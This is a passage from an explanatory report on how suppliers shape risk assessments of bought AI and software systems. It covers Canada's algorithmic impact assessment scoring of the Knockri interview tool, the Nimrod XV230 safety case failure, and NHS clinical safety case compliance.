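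A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could recruit GP practices that were about to buy the same AI scribe and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get a blank form and the supplier's technical facts, the second the supplier's full draft, and the third a full draft by someone with no stake in the sale. Without the third group, the researchers couldn't tell whether practices were reacting to the supplier's slant or just to getting a completed form.

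Before the trial, a panel of clinicians, patients and data protection specialists would visit each practice and list the risks it should consider. Scorers would then check how many of those risks appeared in the approved DPIA and how far its ratings differed from the panel's. The scorers would need versions in a standard layout and wording, so that they couldn't recognise the supplier's text. A few months later, the researchers would return to see which promised safeguards existed. They would also need to record the hours each practice spent, since a supplier's draft that was just as good and saved two days of work would be a benefit.

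The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 47% of the DPIAs in one group fell short on risks to people, as in the EDPS survey, and a better method would cut this to 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 practices in each of the three groups, or 270 in all. Each group would be larger than the EDPS's whole collection of 79 DPIAs.

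In a cheaper experiment, researchers could give DPOs a supplier's draft for an imaginary council, with some false statements added and some important risks removed, and count how many of each the DPOs caught. The measured catch rates would replace the invented ones in the earlier repairs example. The experiment would not show whether a council's managers would listen to a DPO who found problems, and the Palantir pilot suggests they might not.

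## How does Canada's algorithmic impact assessment work when the system is bought?

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), and publish the result, whether they build an automated decision system or buy one. But they score themselves, and for a bought system they have to get many of the answers from the supplier.

### How the score works

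The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for other federal departments, runs the questionnaire under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Its guide to the current version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, or safeguards, worth up to 77. Questions about the data the system uses can add 55 risk points and those about its effects on people another 52, together almost two-thirds of the maximum. Nine other risk questions, worth 17 points, cover the system itself, including who developed and configured it.

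The tool takes 15% off the risk score for safeguards, but only if the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum. On the current form, that maximum is 77, so a department needs at least 62 points to get the reduction. The final score, as a percentage of the 169 possible risk points, determines the impact level. The point ranges in this table are converted from the official percentages.

| Impact level | Share of maximum | Points on the current form | Peer review |
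|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | 43–84 | At least one expert |
| III: high | 51–75% | 85–126 | At least one expert |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | 127–169 | At least two experts and two independent reports |

Suppose a system has a risk score of 48, which is 28% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points it stays at level II and needs a reviewer, but one more point lowers the risk score to 41, which moves the system to level I, where nobody has to review it. Only scores just above a boundary are this sensitive. A system with 60 risk points would be at level II with or without the reduction.

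At every impact level, the department must consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor its results, and give people a way to challenge decisions. It must also fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It publishes the second version on the government's open data portal and reviews it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The other duties grow with the level. At level I, version 0.10.0 of the tool, in use around 2024, added only one duty, which was to publish an explanation of how the system reaches common results. Departments did not have to notify the people affected, train staff or get special approval, and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, an older level II assessment of a tool that sorted unemployment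 insurance claims, lists a plain-language notice on every service channel and an explanation for anyone refused a benefit or service. At levels III and IV, humans are more involved in decisions, and departments need plans to keep the service running if the system fails.

### When the department doesn't know the answer

A supplier may not know some details of its system, or may refuse to disclose them. When an answer is unknown, the Secretariat tells departments to "select the lowest score option for the question". This rule is strict for questions about safeguards, since a department that can't find out whether the supplier logs changes to its model gets no points for a log. But it is lenient for questions about risk, where the lowest score means the lowest risk.

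Under version 0.10.0 of the assessment, a department had to add four points if a private company had collected the system's training data, but only one if the department had collected the data itself, as in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a later claims tool that it built in-house. A department that couldn't find out who collected the data would have to choose an option worth at most one point. The same version added three points if the algorithm was a trade secret. A department would therefore add up to four points if its supplier kept both the algorithm and the source of the data secret, and the same four if the supplier disclosed both and a private company had collected the data.

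The Secretariat may have had early projects in mind. At the start of the design phase, a team often can't say what data it will use or how its system will explain a result, and giving every unknown the highest risk score would push many harmless projects into level IV. That reason is much weaker just before launch. Using the highest score for unknown risks in the second assessment would give the department a reason to press the supplier for answers and the supplier a reason to provide them.

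For now, the main protection is the contract. The Secretariat tells departments to consult their lawyers before buying a system, and to consider whether licences or trade secrets would keep them from examining and testing it.

### Who checks the answers

For the peer reviews that begin at level II, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, published in January 2025, allows departments to choose reviewers from:

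- federal, provincial or municipal government;
- universities and colleges;
- civil society groups, including labour unions and professional associations;
- third-party vendors and other outside organisations;
- an advisory board specified by the Secretariat.

Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience, though a department can accept a mix of education and experience instead. The Secretariat expects both technical and ethical expertise to be relevant. It strongly recommends more than one reviewer at every level, since few people can judge both a model's error rates and its effects on disabled applicants.

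A contracted vendor can therefore review another vendor's product. The guide's first example of a conflict of interest is involvement in a system's design or implementation, which would cover a supplier reviewing its own product, though the guide doesn't ban this outright. Reviewers must disclose such conflicts, and the department must assess and mitigate them before it signs an agreement. If it can't, it should find another reviewer. It's hard to see how a department could mitigate the conflict when a company reviews its own product, so in practice the rule should exclude the supplier.

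The guide allows payment for the review but also treats it as a possible conflict of interest. The Secretariat advises departments to document the fee and, where possible, pay the reviewer's institution instead of the reviewer. It also prefers experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, because each might be lenient with the other.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist*, the reviewer first checks whether the documents support the answers in the AIA, and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. If the AIA needs correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. The reviewer then looks at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself.

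When the system is bought, this examination may consist mostly of reading. The department must make sure that the supplier's documents are available, but the reviewer gets access to the model only "where possible" and doesn't necessarily repeat the tests. If the supplier claims that its product works equally well for all groups, the reviewer may have only the supplier's own study to judge that claim by. An experienced reviewer might still notice that the study used 40 people, or that none of them had a speech impairment.

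The reviewer's report and the department's response go to the senior official in charge of the programme before launch. The department then publishes the report. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full publication, the department can publish a plain-language summary instead and explain why. The department writes this summary in consultation with the reviewer, so a supplier's claim of confidentiality can leave the public with the department's account of the reviewer's findings.

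The larger weakness is that the impact level under review also determines whether a review is required. An expert may correct a system wrongly scored at level II instead of III, but no expert has to check one wrongly scored at level I. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for a review, so a department with a system near the boundary between levels I and II has a practical reason to prefer level I, as does a supplier waiting to start work.

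### The Knockri assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has used the assessment tool on one of its own purchases. Its human resources staff planned to try Knockri, a product that scores recorded job interviews, on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot used version 0.10.0 of the tool. The document is undated, but it lists April 2024 as the expected date for other work still under way.

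Candidates record spoken answers to set questions. The software transcribes each answer, and a language model picks out the work-related behaviours the candidate describes. It then compares these with a list of behaviours for that question. A candidate who mentions six of ten listed behaviours scores 60% for that answer. The overall score is the average across the questions.

The department had sensible reasons to try this. Interviewing 400 candidates in person would take more than 400 hours, so many would never get an interview. The department also planned real safeguards. A human resources adviser would review every candidate, whatever the software's score, and staff could listen to the recordings. Candidates could ask for an in-person interview instead. The department planned to compare the software's scores with those of human interviewers and, "where technically feasible", to look for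 differences between demographic groups.

The risk questions added up to 33 points, and 15 of those came from four answers showing that someone outside the department had developed the system or held the data. The algorithm was a trade secret (3 points), other people had developed the system (4), and a third party had collected the training data (4) and the input data (4). Employment and Social Development Canada scored 2 on the same four questions for its in-house tool. A Knockri-like system built by the Secretariat with its own data would have scored about 20, so the questionnaire treats buying a system as riskier than building one.

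The safeguards earned 37 points, 24 of them from questions about procedural fairness. Most of those 24 points were for records kept by the software or its operators, such as which version produced a score and who changed the system. The department would have needed Knockri's help to answer many of these questions. The 37 points were enough to reduce the impact score from 33 to 28, which put the system at level I, where peer review isn't required.

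### How close the score was

The results page gives scores in points, not percentages. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions, with maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. By those figures, a risk score of 33 is 26.2% of the maximum, or level II, and a score of 28 is 22.2%, or level I. The department needed 36.8 mitigation points for the discount, so it had no points to spare.

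That edition of the guide has no version number, but it fits the Knockri assessment, which has exactly 34 scored mitigation questions, while version 0.9.1 had 33. On GitHub, where the tool's developers keep its code, a user calculated from the maximum of 126 that level I runs from 0 to 31 points and level II from 32 to 63. An assessment by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, IRCC (2023), had 35 mitigation points and no discount. The lack of a discount is consistent with a maximum of 46, although that assessment may have used a different version.

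One of Knockri's 37 mitigation points came from answering yes to whether the department had undertaken a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a separate study of risks to personal data. The explanation under the answer describes what the PIA "will" examine and gives an estimated completion date of April 2024. The answer is defensible if "undertaken" includes work in progress, but an unfinished PIA can't yet have shown whether the privacy risks were acceptable. Without the point for this answer, the mitigation score would have been 36, too low for the discount, and the system would have needed a peer reviewer.

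The department earned another point by promising to de-identify personal information. When asked for its method, it wrote that it would keep the information for five years and then delete it, or delete it sooner on request. De-identification means removing the details that link data to a person, which keeping the data intact for five years does not do. Losing this point alone would also have cost the department the discount.

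### Did Knockri use personal information?

The most puzzling answer is the "no" to whether the system would use personal information as input data. The input was recordings of candidates talking about their working lives, and elsewhere in the document the department describes candidates' email addresses and audio recordings as personal information.

In its in-house assessment under the same version, Employment and Social Development Canada answered yes to this question and got four points. It got two more because the information was used to make decisions about the same people. If the Secretariat had given the same two answers, Knockri's risk score would have been 39. The discount would have reduced that to 33, still level II.

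The "no" also doesn't fit the mitigation answers. The department earned three points for protecting personal information, one each for the PIA, an agreement on sharing the information, and de-identifying it. If the system involved no personal information, it's hard to see why those points should count, and without them the mitigation score drops to 34. The department's own description of the recordings rules out the argument that the scores Knockri produces are personal information but the recordings it takes in are not.

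| How the answers are treated | Risk points | Mitigation points | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33 | 37 | 28 | I |
| No point for the unfinished PIA | 33 | 36 | 33 | II |
| No personal information, and no points for protecting it | 33 | 34 | 33 | II |
| Personal information counted as a risk | 39 | 37 | 33 | II |
| Personal information counted, and no point for the PIA | 39 | 36 | 39 | II |

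This combination of answers could have arisen without bad faith, because the questionnaire has dozens of items and people from different teams may have answered different parts. The project team had consulted several internal groups, including the Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer, which maintains the tool and oversees compliance with the directive. If the department that wrote the rules could publish these answers, a less experienced department could easily do the same.

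The problem also arises when the system isn't bought. Employment and Social Development Canada scored its first claims-sorting tool under version 0.9.1 and answered yes when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, which added three points. The tool scored 27, which put it at level II. The department assessed the later tool under version 0.10.0 and answered no to that question. That tool scored 30 but was placed at level I, because the Secretariat had raised the maximum between versions. If the scrutiny question was still worth three points, a yes would have raised the score to 33 and put the later tool at level II as well. Some answers could reasonably differ because the first tool sorted a one-off backlog of old claims, but both tools dealt with recalculations in the same benefits programme.

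### Where the reasons came from

The Knockri assessment names the department's respondents, but the form has no field for who wrote which answer. Readers therefore can't tell who drafted the assessment, and nothing in it shows that the supplier did. They can see how much the department relied on Knockri's evidence.

The department describes the risk of algorithmic bias as "of minimal concern", partly because Knockri had provided documents showing that its predictions were equally good across demographic groups. The department also relied on technical documentation which said that small differences in transcription accuracy between groups had no effect on the results. These claims may be true, but the department had not yet run its own tests, so there was little evidence beyond Knockri's own claims that the system would treat a candidate with a strong accent fairly.

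Other passages read like a sales brochure. The department writes that Knockri stands out from other vendors for its "incomparable levels of customization and transparency", although it had recorded that the algorithm was a trade secret. It names one rival, HireVue, but gives no test results or prices for it. It refers readers to Knockri's patent for a comparison with earlier inventions. A patent can show that a method is new, but it's weak evidence of which product treats candidates most fairly.

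Some of the department's own reasoning is also weak. It rated the effect on candidates' economic interests as "little to no impact", partly because "the number of job openings remains static" however the employer chooses. That reasoning works for candidates as a group, since one person's loss is another's gain. But the question on the form is about the interests of individuals, and an individual can miss out on a job because the software misheard an answer.

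### The department's own list of privacy risks

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat later published a summary of the finished privacy impact assessment, *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*. It lists nine potential risks, seven of which can be compared with answers in the algorithmic impact assessment.

| Subject | AIA | PIA summary |
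|---|---|---|
| Personal information | The system doesn't use it as input | Knockri collects and stores sensitive personal information, which a breach could expose |
| Bias | Minimal concern, and no new barriers for people with disabilities | The software could discriminate, for example by disability or cultural difference |
| Accuracy | "Very effective" at meeting needs | It may not evaluate candidates' skills accurately |
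| Transparency | The process isn't difficult to interpret or explain | Candidates may not understand or be able to challenge a result |
| Recourse | A process exists (2 points) | Candidates may have little recourse after a breach or discrimination |
| Security | The design included privacy and security from the start (1 point) | The department didn't know whether data moving between it and Knockri was encrypted |
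| Retention | Deletion after five years, or earlier on request | Knockri may keep data longer than necessary |

The other two risks were that candidates might have limited control over their data and that the department might not comply with privacy and employment law.

Some of these differences are not contradictions. The PIA listed what could go wrong, while the AIA often described the system as its team expected it to work. The summary also lists safeguards, including encryption and human checks of the software's results, that are expected to reduce the privacy risks to a low or acceptable level.

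But the PIA is more useful for deciding what to check. Its encryption entry, for example, identifies something the department didn't know and could ask Knockri about in one email. In the AIA, a "yes" worth one point hides the same uncertainty. The PIA also had no score to keep under a threshold, which may have made it easier to write down uncomfortable possibilities.

A reviewer with both documents would probably have noticed the answer about personal information within an hour. To catch cases like this, the Secretariat could base the peer review requirement on the score before the discount. A department with good safeguards would still have lighter duties otherwise, but someone else would first check that it had those safeguards. For Knockri, this would have meant one reviewer for a pilot involving about 350 people, which seems reasonable.

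### The government's case for the tool

The best argument for Canada's approach is that outsiders can check the scoring. The department published each scored answer with its points, so a journalist, a rejected candidate or a rival supplier can recalculate the result and find the answer that decides it. This makes even a badly scored assessment more useful to a critic than a private one of unknown quality. In Britain or the EU, the equivalent reasoning would usually be in a DPIA that the customer doesn't have to publish.

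The online form for version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is free to use, and its code is public. Its developers estimate that the questionnaire takes at least 35 minutes. Users can fill it in as often as they like, and their answers stay on their own computers. A department could therefore try different answers until it reached level I, leaving no record of the earlier attempts, though there's no evidence that any department has done so.

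The Secretariat has also kept changing the rules. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that Secretariat officials described the AIA as a work in progress and had revised its questions, requirements and scoring since 2019. The current form has 106 questions, up from 85 in the earlier edition of the guide. Consultations can now earn up to 10 mitigation points instead of 2, so a department that consults only its own lawyers and technical staff may find it harder to get the discount.

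Some of these changes followed criticism from inside the government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, found that the directive didn't require departments to release any information about completed peer reviews, didn't say when those reviews should take place, and was unclear about when departments had to release their AIAs. The report also noted that the directive dealt with bias in data but not with bias arising from the model, which matters for a department that buys a finished model and never sees its training data.

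According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the government amended the directive in April 2023 to require departments to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launch. The amendments also extended the directive to internal services, such as human resources.

Jason Millar recalls in the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government* that nobody else in the world was doing this kind of peer review when Canada introduced it. Millar helped design the process and, with Kelly Bronson, wrote the 2020 report behind much of the Secretariat's guidance, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but his claim is only about how early Canada started. A department that wants a reviewer today has a detailed guide to follow, unlike GP practices with a supplier's DPIA.

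### How many assessments are public?

The argument from publication depends on departments publishing their assessments, and the available counts are low. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported that departments had published only 18 AIAs when the article was written, although the directive dates from 2019. A tracking project at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools and found public government assessments for 4% of them, or about 12.

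Neither number is a compliance rate, because the directive covers only systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. A department doesn't need an AIA for a translation program or a chatbot that helps staff draft emails. To calculate how many departments break the rule, someone would have to work out how many of the 303 tools it covers.

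The directive's limited scope is a concern. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported on a draft internal review that raised the use of AI in federal policing as a future issue. Police may use an algorithm to plan patrols or suggest a suspect's identity. The algorithm's output can greatly affect what officers do next, but it isn't quite a decision, so a police force that buys such a tool might not have to complete an AIA.

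In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems across federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. Departments had developed 43.3% of the systems in-house, and outside vendors had developed 38.1%. Microsoft accounted for 46 systems, which is almost 30% of the vendor-built systems if all 46 count as vendor-built. If departments relied on Microsoft for answers, its wording could appear in many of their assessments.

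Das and colleagues found few completed AIAs among the entries and concluded that what departments had documented fell short of the formal requirement. Their study can't show how much of that gap is non-compliance, because about 86% of the systems were for government employees and 44% were still in development, so many may not have needed a published AIA yet, or at all. The entries also often included little about how staff should interpret a system's output or how confident they should be in it. A good AIA should contain this information, but a supplier is unlikely to volunteer it.

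A reader could now search the register for vendor-built systems that help decide people's applications, then look for each one's AIA. The search would still miss some systems. The OECD describes the register as an early version that the government assembled from existing sources, including AIAs, freedom of information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Das and colleagues couldn't find Chinook in the register, although it may be there under another name. Chinook is a well-known tool that immigration staff use to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits.

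## What happens when suppliers write the safety case?

A supplier can argue in a safety case that its product is safe under certain conditions, but it can't confirm that those conditions hold wherever a customer uses the product. After a fire on a British military aircraft killed 14 people in 2006, an inquiry found that the manufacturer's work on the safety case was seriously defective, and that neither the customer nor its independent adviser had read it properly. English health rules now require two safety cases, one from the supplier and one from the customer, but NHS bodies have neither on record for most of their systems.

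### How the argument fits together

In Canada's questionnaire, a department picks answers and the tool adds up the points. The writer of a safety case instead has to give reasons why a system is safe, and those reasons need to hold only for the stated use. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, describes that use as "a given application in a given operating environment".

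The claim is what the writer wants the reader to accept, and the context is the conditions under which the claim should hold. The evidence might be test results, inspections or incident records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting it into smaller claims that are easier to check. Engineers often draw these parts as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

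Suppose a company sells AI software that checks chest X-rays and moves any with signs of a collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. The product and its figures are imaginary.

| Part | The supplier's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The software does not cause dangerous delays in diagnosing a collapsed lung. |
| Context | The patients are adults, the images come from fixed X-ray machines, and a radiologist reads every image within four hours. |
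| Argument | The software moves most collapsed lungs to the front. A radiologist sees the rest within four hours, which is soon enough for a stable patient. |
| Evidence | The software flagged 475 of 500 collapsed lungs in a test, and a panel of doctors judged a four-hour wait acceptable. |

Suppose a hospital buys the software. Its radiologists are short-staffed at weekends, when an image at the back of the queue can wait 20 hours. If the hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs a year and the software misses 5% of them, as in the test, ten patients a year will lose the chance to move to the front of the queue, and some of them will arrive at weekends. The emergency department also uses portable machines for its sickest patients, so the 5% figure may not apply to those patients.

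Everything in the supplier's case could still be true. The supplier could add a line requiring the hospital to read every image within four hours, but that would only turn an assumption about the hospital into an instruction. Someone at the hospital has to check the weekend queue to see whether images are read in time.

Dividing the work between supplier and user can make sense. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority explains that this works because airlines all operate in a stable, well-understood context, whereas the armed forces use each aircraft differently. Hospitals also vary widely in how they staff and run their departments, so a supplier's assumptions need more checking there than at an airline.

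The British tradition also gives users a reason to do the thinking themselves. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster that killed 167 people, described a safety case as "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". An operator demonstrates little to itself by signing a safety case that someone else wrote.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

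On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel, which had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, had reached a very hot air duct in a bay low in the fuselage, where the crew couldn't get to the fire and there was no system to put it out. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve and the duct worked as their designers intended, but modifications over 20 years had made it possible for escaping fuel to reach a source of ignition.

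Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary, in which he calls the actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team in charge of the Nimrod managed the project and did the third phase itself, finishing in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that BAE Systems charged several hundred thousand pounds.

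BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". For many of these, it offered only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task properly, and the review found that it deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

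The safety case was also wrong about the aircraft, as the Military Aviation Authority's account of it shows.

| According to the safety case | On the actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. |
| Crews used the hot duct only when starting the engines. | They routinely used it throughout the flight. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none. |
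| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | There were 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected the entries about the duct and the leaks in a short conversation. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

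### Why the customer and the adviser let it through

The MOD team gave the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. The team got too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, didn't read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and signed off the work anyway. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself, and classed H73 as "tolerable".

QinetiQ never established what its role was. It sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave said in a speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

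People in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To anyone who believes that, writing or reading the safety case looks like a formality. But the long record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft were ageing, their crews were flying them harder than before, and earlier fuel leaks hadn't alarmed anyone.

The case is strong evidence against relying on a supplier's finished document, but it doesn't show that customers make better judgements when they write their own. The MOD team itself chose the fatal "tolerable" rating. It was working while its parent organisation was reorganising and had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave counted those pressures among the causes.

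Soon after the review was published, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how the company had applied its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. But according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, the company also said in an emailed statement that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. That is partly fair, since the review could name only the most likely source of the fuel, though it concluded with certainty that the duct ignited it. QinetiQ said that it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. Three weeks later, Campaign Against Arms Trade's press release *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) suggested that BAE's chairman was less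 contrite than the company's first statement.

### Who should own the safety case

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have the regulator or the armed forces write and maintain them instead of the manufacturers. The people who fly and repair the aircraft would have a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one short document, which the regulator would own. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority and an MOD with enough skill to be an "intelligent customer". He added that the MOD should seek to recover what it had paid BAE Systems for the safety case.

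The MOD accepted most of this, at least in principle, but moved less of the work in-house than he had proposed. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* describes what had changed by 2012. The new authority, which opened in April 2010, audits safety cases but doesn't own them. Once an aircraft is in service, the commanders responsible for operating it own its safety case, but industry still supplies the initial one for the design.

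This compromise is reasonable, because the manufacturer has the design data and the air force knows how it flies the aircraft. But the panel reported that ownership of the safety case might need to be clearer, both at the design stage and in operation. The Nimrod's 2004 handover had gone wrong at much the same point.

Some of Haddon-Cave's criticisms had been made before. He cited a railway inspector who had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". The consultants' clients were supposed to learn about their own risks by writing the safety cases themselves.

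### Two safety cases in English healthcare

Under the DCB0129 and DCB0160 standards, the supplier and the customer must each produce a safety case for the same product. Both standards are legal requirements under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, explains how the two fit together.

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
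|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The manufacturer | Each organisation that uses the product |
| What it covers | Risks from design and development, and from later product changes | Risks from introducing, using, updating and retiring the product in that organisation |
| How many safety cases | One per product, which every customer can use | A new one for every organisation |
| When the writer must act again | When the product changes or someone reports a clinical incident | When the organisation's system or its use of it changes |

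In both cases, a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, assesses how severe each harm could be and what would reduce the risk. A clinical safety case report then summarises the argument and evidence.

The supplier's DCB0129 report for the X-ray software would include the test on 500 collapsed lungs and the four-hour assumption. The hospital's DCB0160 report should include the 20-hour weekend queue as a hazard, with a severity, a likelihood and a safeguard. The hospital might pay for a radiologist on Saturdays, or keep portable X-rays in a separate queue. It would also need to decide what staff do when the software stops working, and who checks it after an update.

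The second safety case gives the hospital a chance to catch errors like those about the Nimrod's duct, which crews didn't use the way the document described. But it can do so only if the safety officer talks to the people who run the queue. An officer who copies the supplier's list of hazards and changes the hospital's name will repeat the supplier's omissions.

### How many NHS bodies have both?

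Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave figures covering 14,747 deployments, with each product counted once for every organisation that used it. Fewer organisations could give details of their safety cases.

| Safety cases on record | Hospital, mental health and community trusts | Ambulance trusts | Integrated care boards | All |
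|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16.7% | 30.8% | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Supplier's only | 8.2% | 11.5% | 35.5% | 8.7% |
| Customer's only | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Neither | 71.3% | 53.8% | 15.6% | 70.1% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because not every organisation answered every question. About a third of the deployments with a supplier's safety case had none from the customer. Among integrated care boards, the regional planning bodies, the share was nearly half. These boards were much better than the trusts at obtaining the supplier's document, but they often didn't produce their own.

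Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 systems, reported full compliance, so it is possible. Others seemed unsure whose job it was to ask for safety documents. One replied that it didn't request the DCB0129 document when buying, but that suppliers "should provide this by default". Another reviewed its older systems only after a serious incident or when someone developed them further.

A council of clinical safety officers has defended a lighter approach to old software, arguing that the risk is probably lower when a system has run for years without trouble. That may be right for many systems, and a hospital with 300 of them can't assess them all at once. But people believed much the same about the Nimrod, and software errors can be harder to notice than a fuel leak. Oskrochi and colleagues describe a coding error in a version of QRISK2, a calculator doctors use to estimate a patient's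 risk of heart disease and stroke. The error affected at least 260,000 people over seven years before anyone acted on it.

The figures come from the organisations' own records, so a trust that lost a safety case would count as not having one. But the survey didn't measure the quality of safety cases. The researchers know of some that were barely adapted templates, or that one organisation had copied in full from another, so fewer than 17.3% of deployments may have had a real assessment of local risks. The survey didn't include GP practices.

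At least two of the researchers also have a commercial interest in better compliance, which would bring them work. Oskrochi sells clinical safety services, and Keith Grimes founded Curistica, the consultancy whose data protection impact assessment for Surgery Assist appears on the supplier's website. This interest is more of a reason for caution about their recommendations than about the counts, which NHS bodies supplied. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the safety officers' council, called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

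NHS England was reviewing both standards when the study came out in 2025. Oskrochi and colleagues want the new versions to include outside enforcement and a central database of all suppliers' safety cases, which would go well beyond the NHS's registry of AI note-takers. They also want better training for safety officers, who typically get only 9 to 12 hours. Accurx's offer to train someone at a GP practice may therefore meet the formal requirement without making that person confident enough to challenge Accurx.

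In a 2026 follow-up, the same team still treats DCB0129 and DCB0160 as the statutory requirements. The team found that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. It also discusses centralising more of the assessment but warns, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, that some risks depend on how each organisation introduces the technology. A central body could check the X-ray software's test results once for everyone, but it would still have to ask each hospital about its weekend queue.

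### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. One of her objections, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents alongside Haddon-Cave's, is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to signs that it isn't.

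An honest team could do this with the X-ray software. To show that the software works, the team would naturally collect many good images and count how many collapsed lungs it finds. A team told to show that the software is dangerous would go to the emergency department on a Saturday night and test it on blurred images from a portable machine. The second team would learn more about how patients could come to harm.

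A clean record can also seem more reassuring than it should. If the software dangerously delayed care for 1 in 100 patients with a collapsed lung, a test on 300 such patients would still have about a 5% chance of finding no dangerous delays. A writer who wants to prove safety may stop at 300 and report that none occurred.

The bias doesn't depend on a financial motive, so it can affect a hospital that writes its own safety case and is eager to start using the product. A supplier has the same tendency and also wants to make a sale.

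Leveson also made a broader claim against safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), writing that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation … A review*, remarks on how much attention this "bold statement" attracted. The higher rates are weak evidence by themselves, because offshore drilling is inherently dangerous. A fair test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases.

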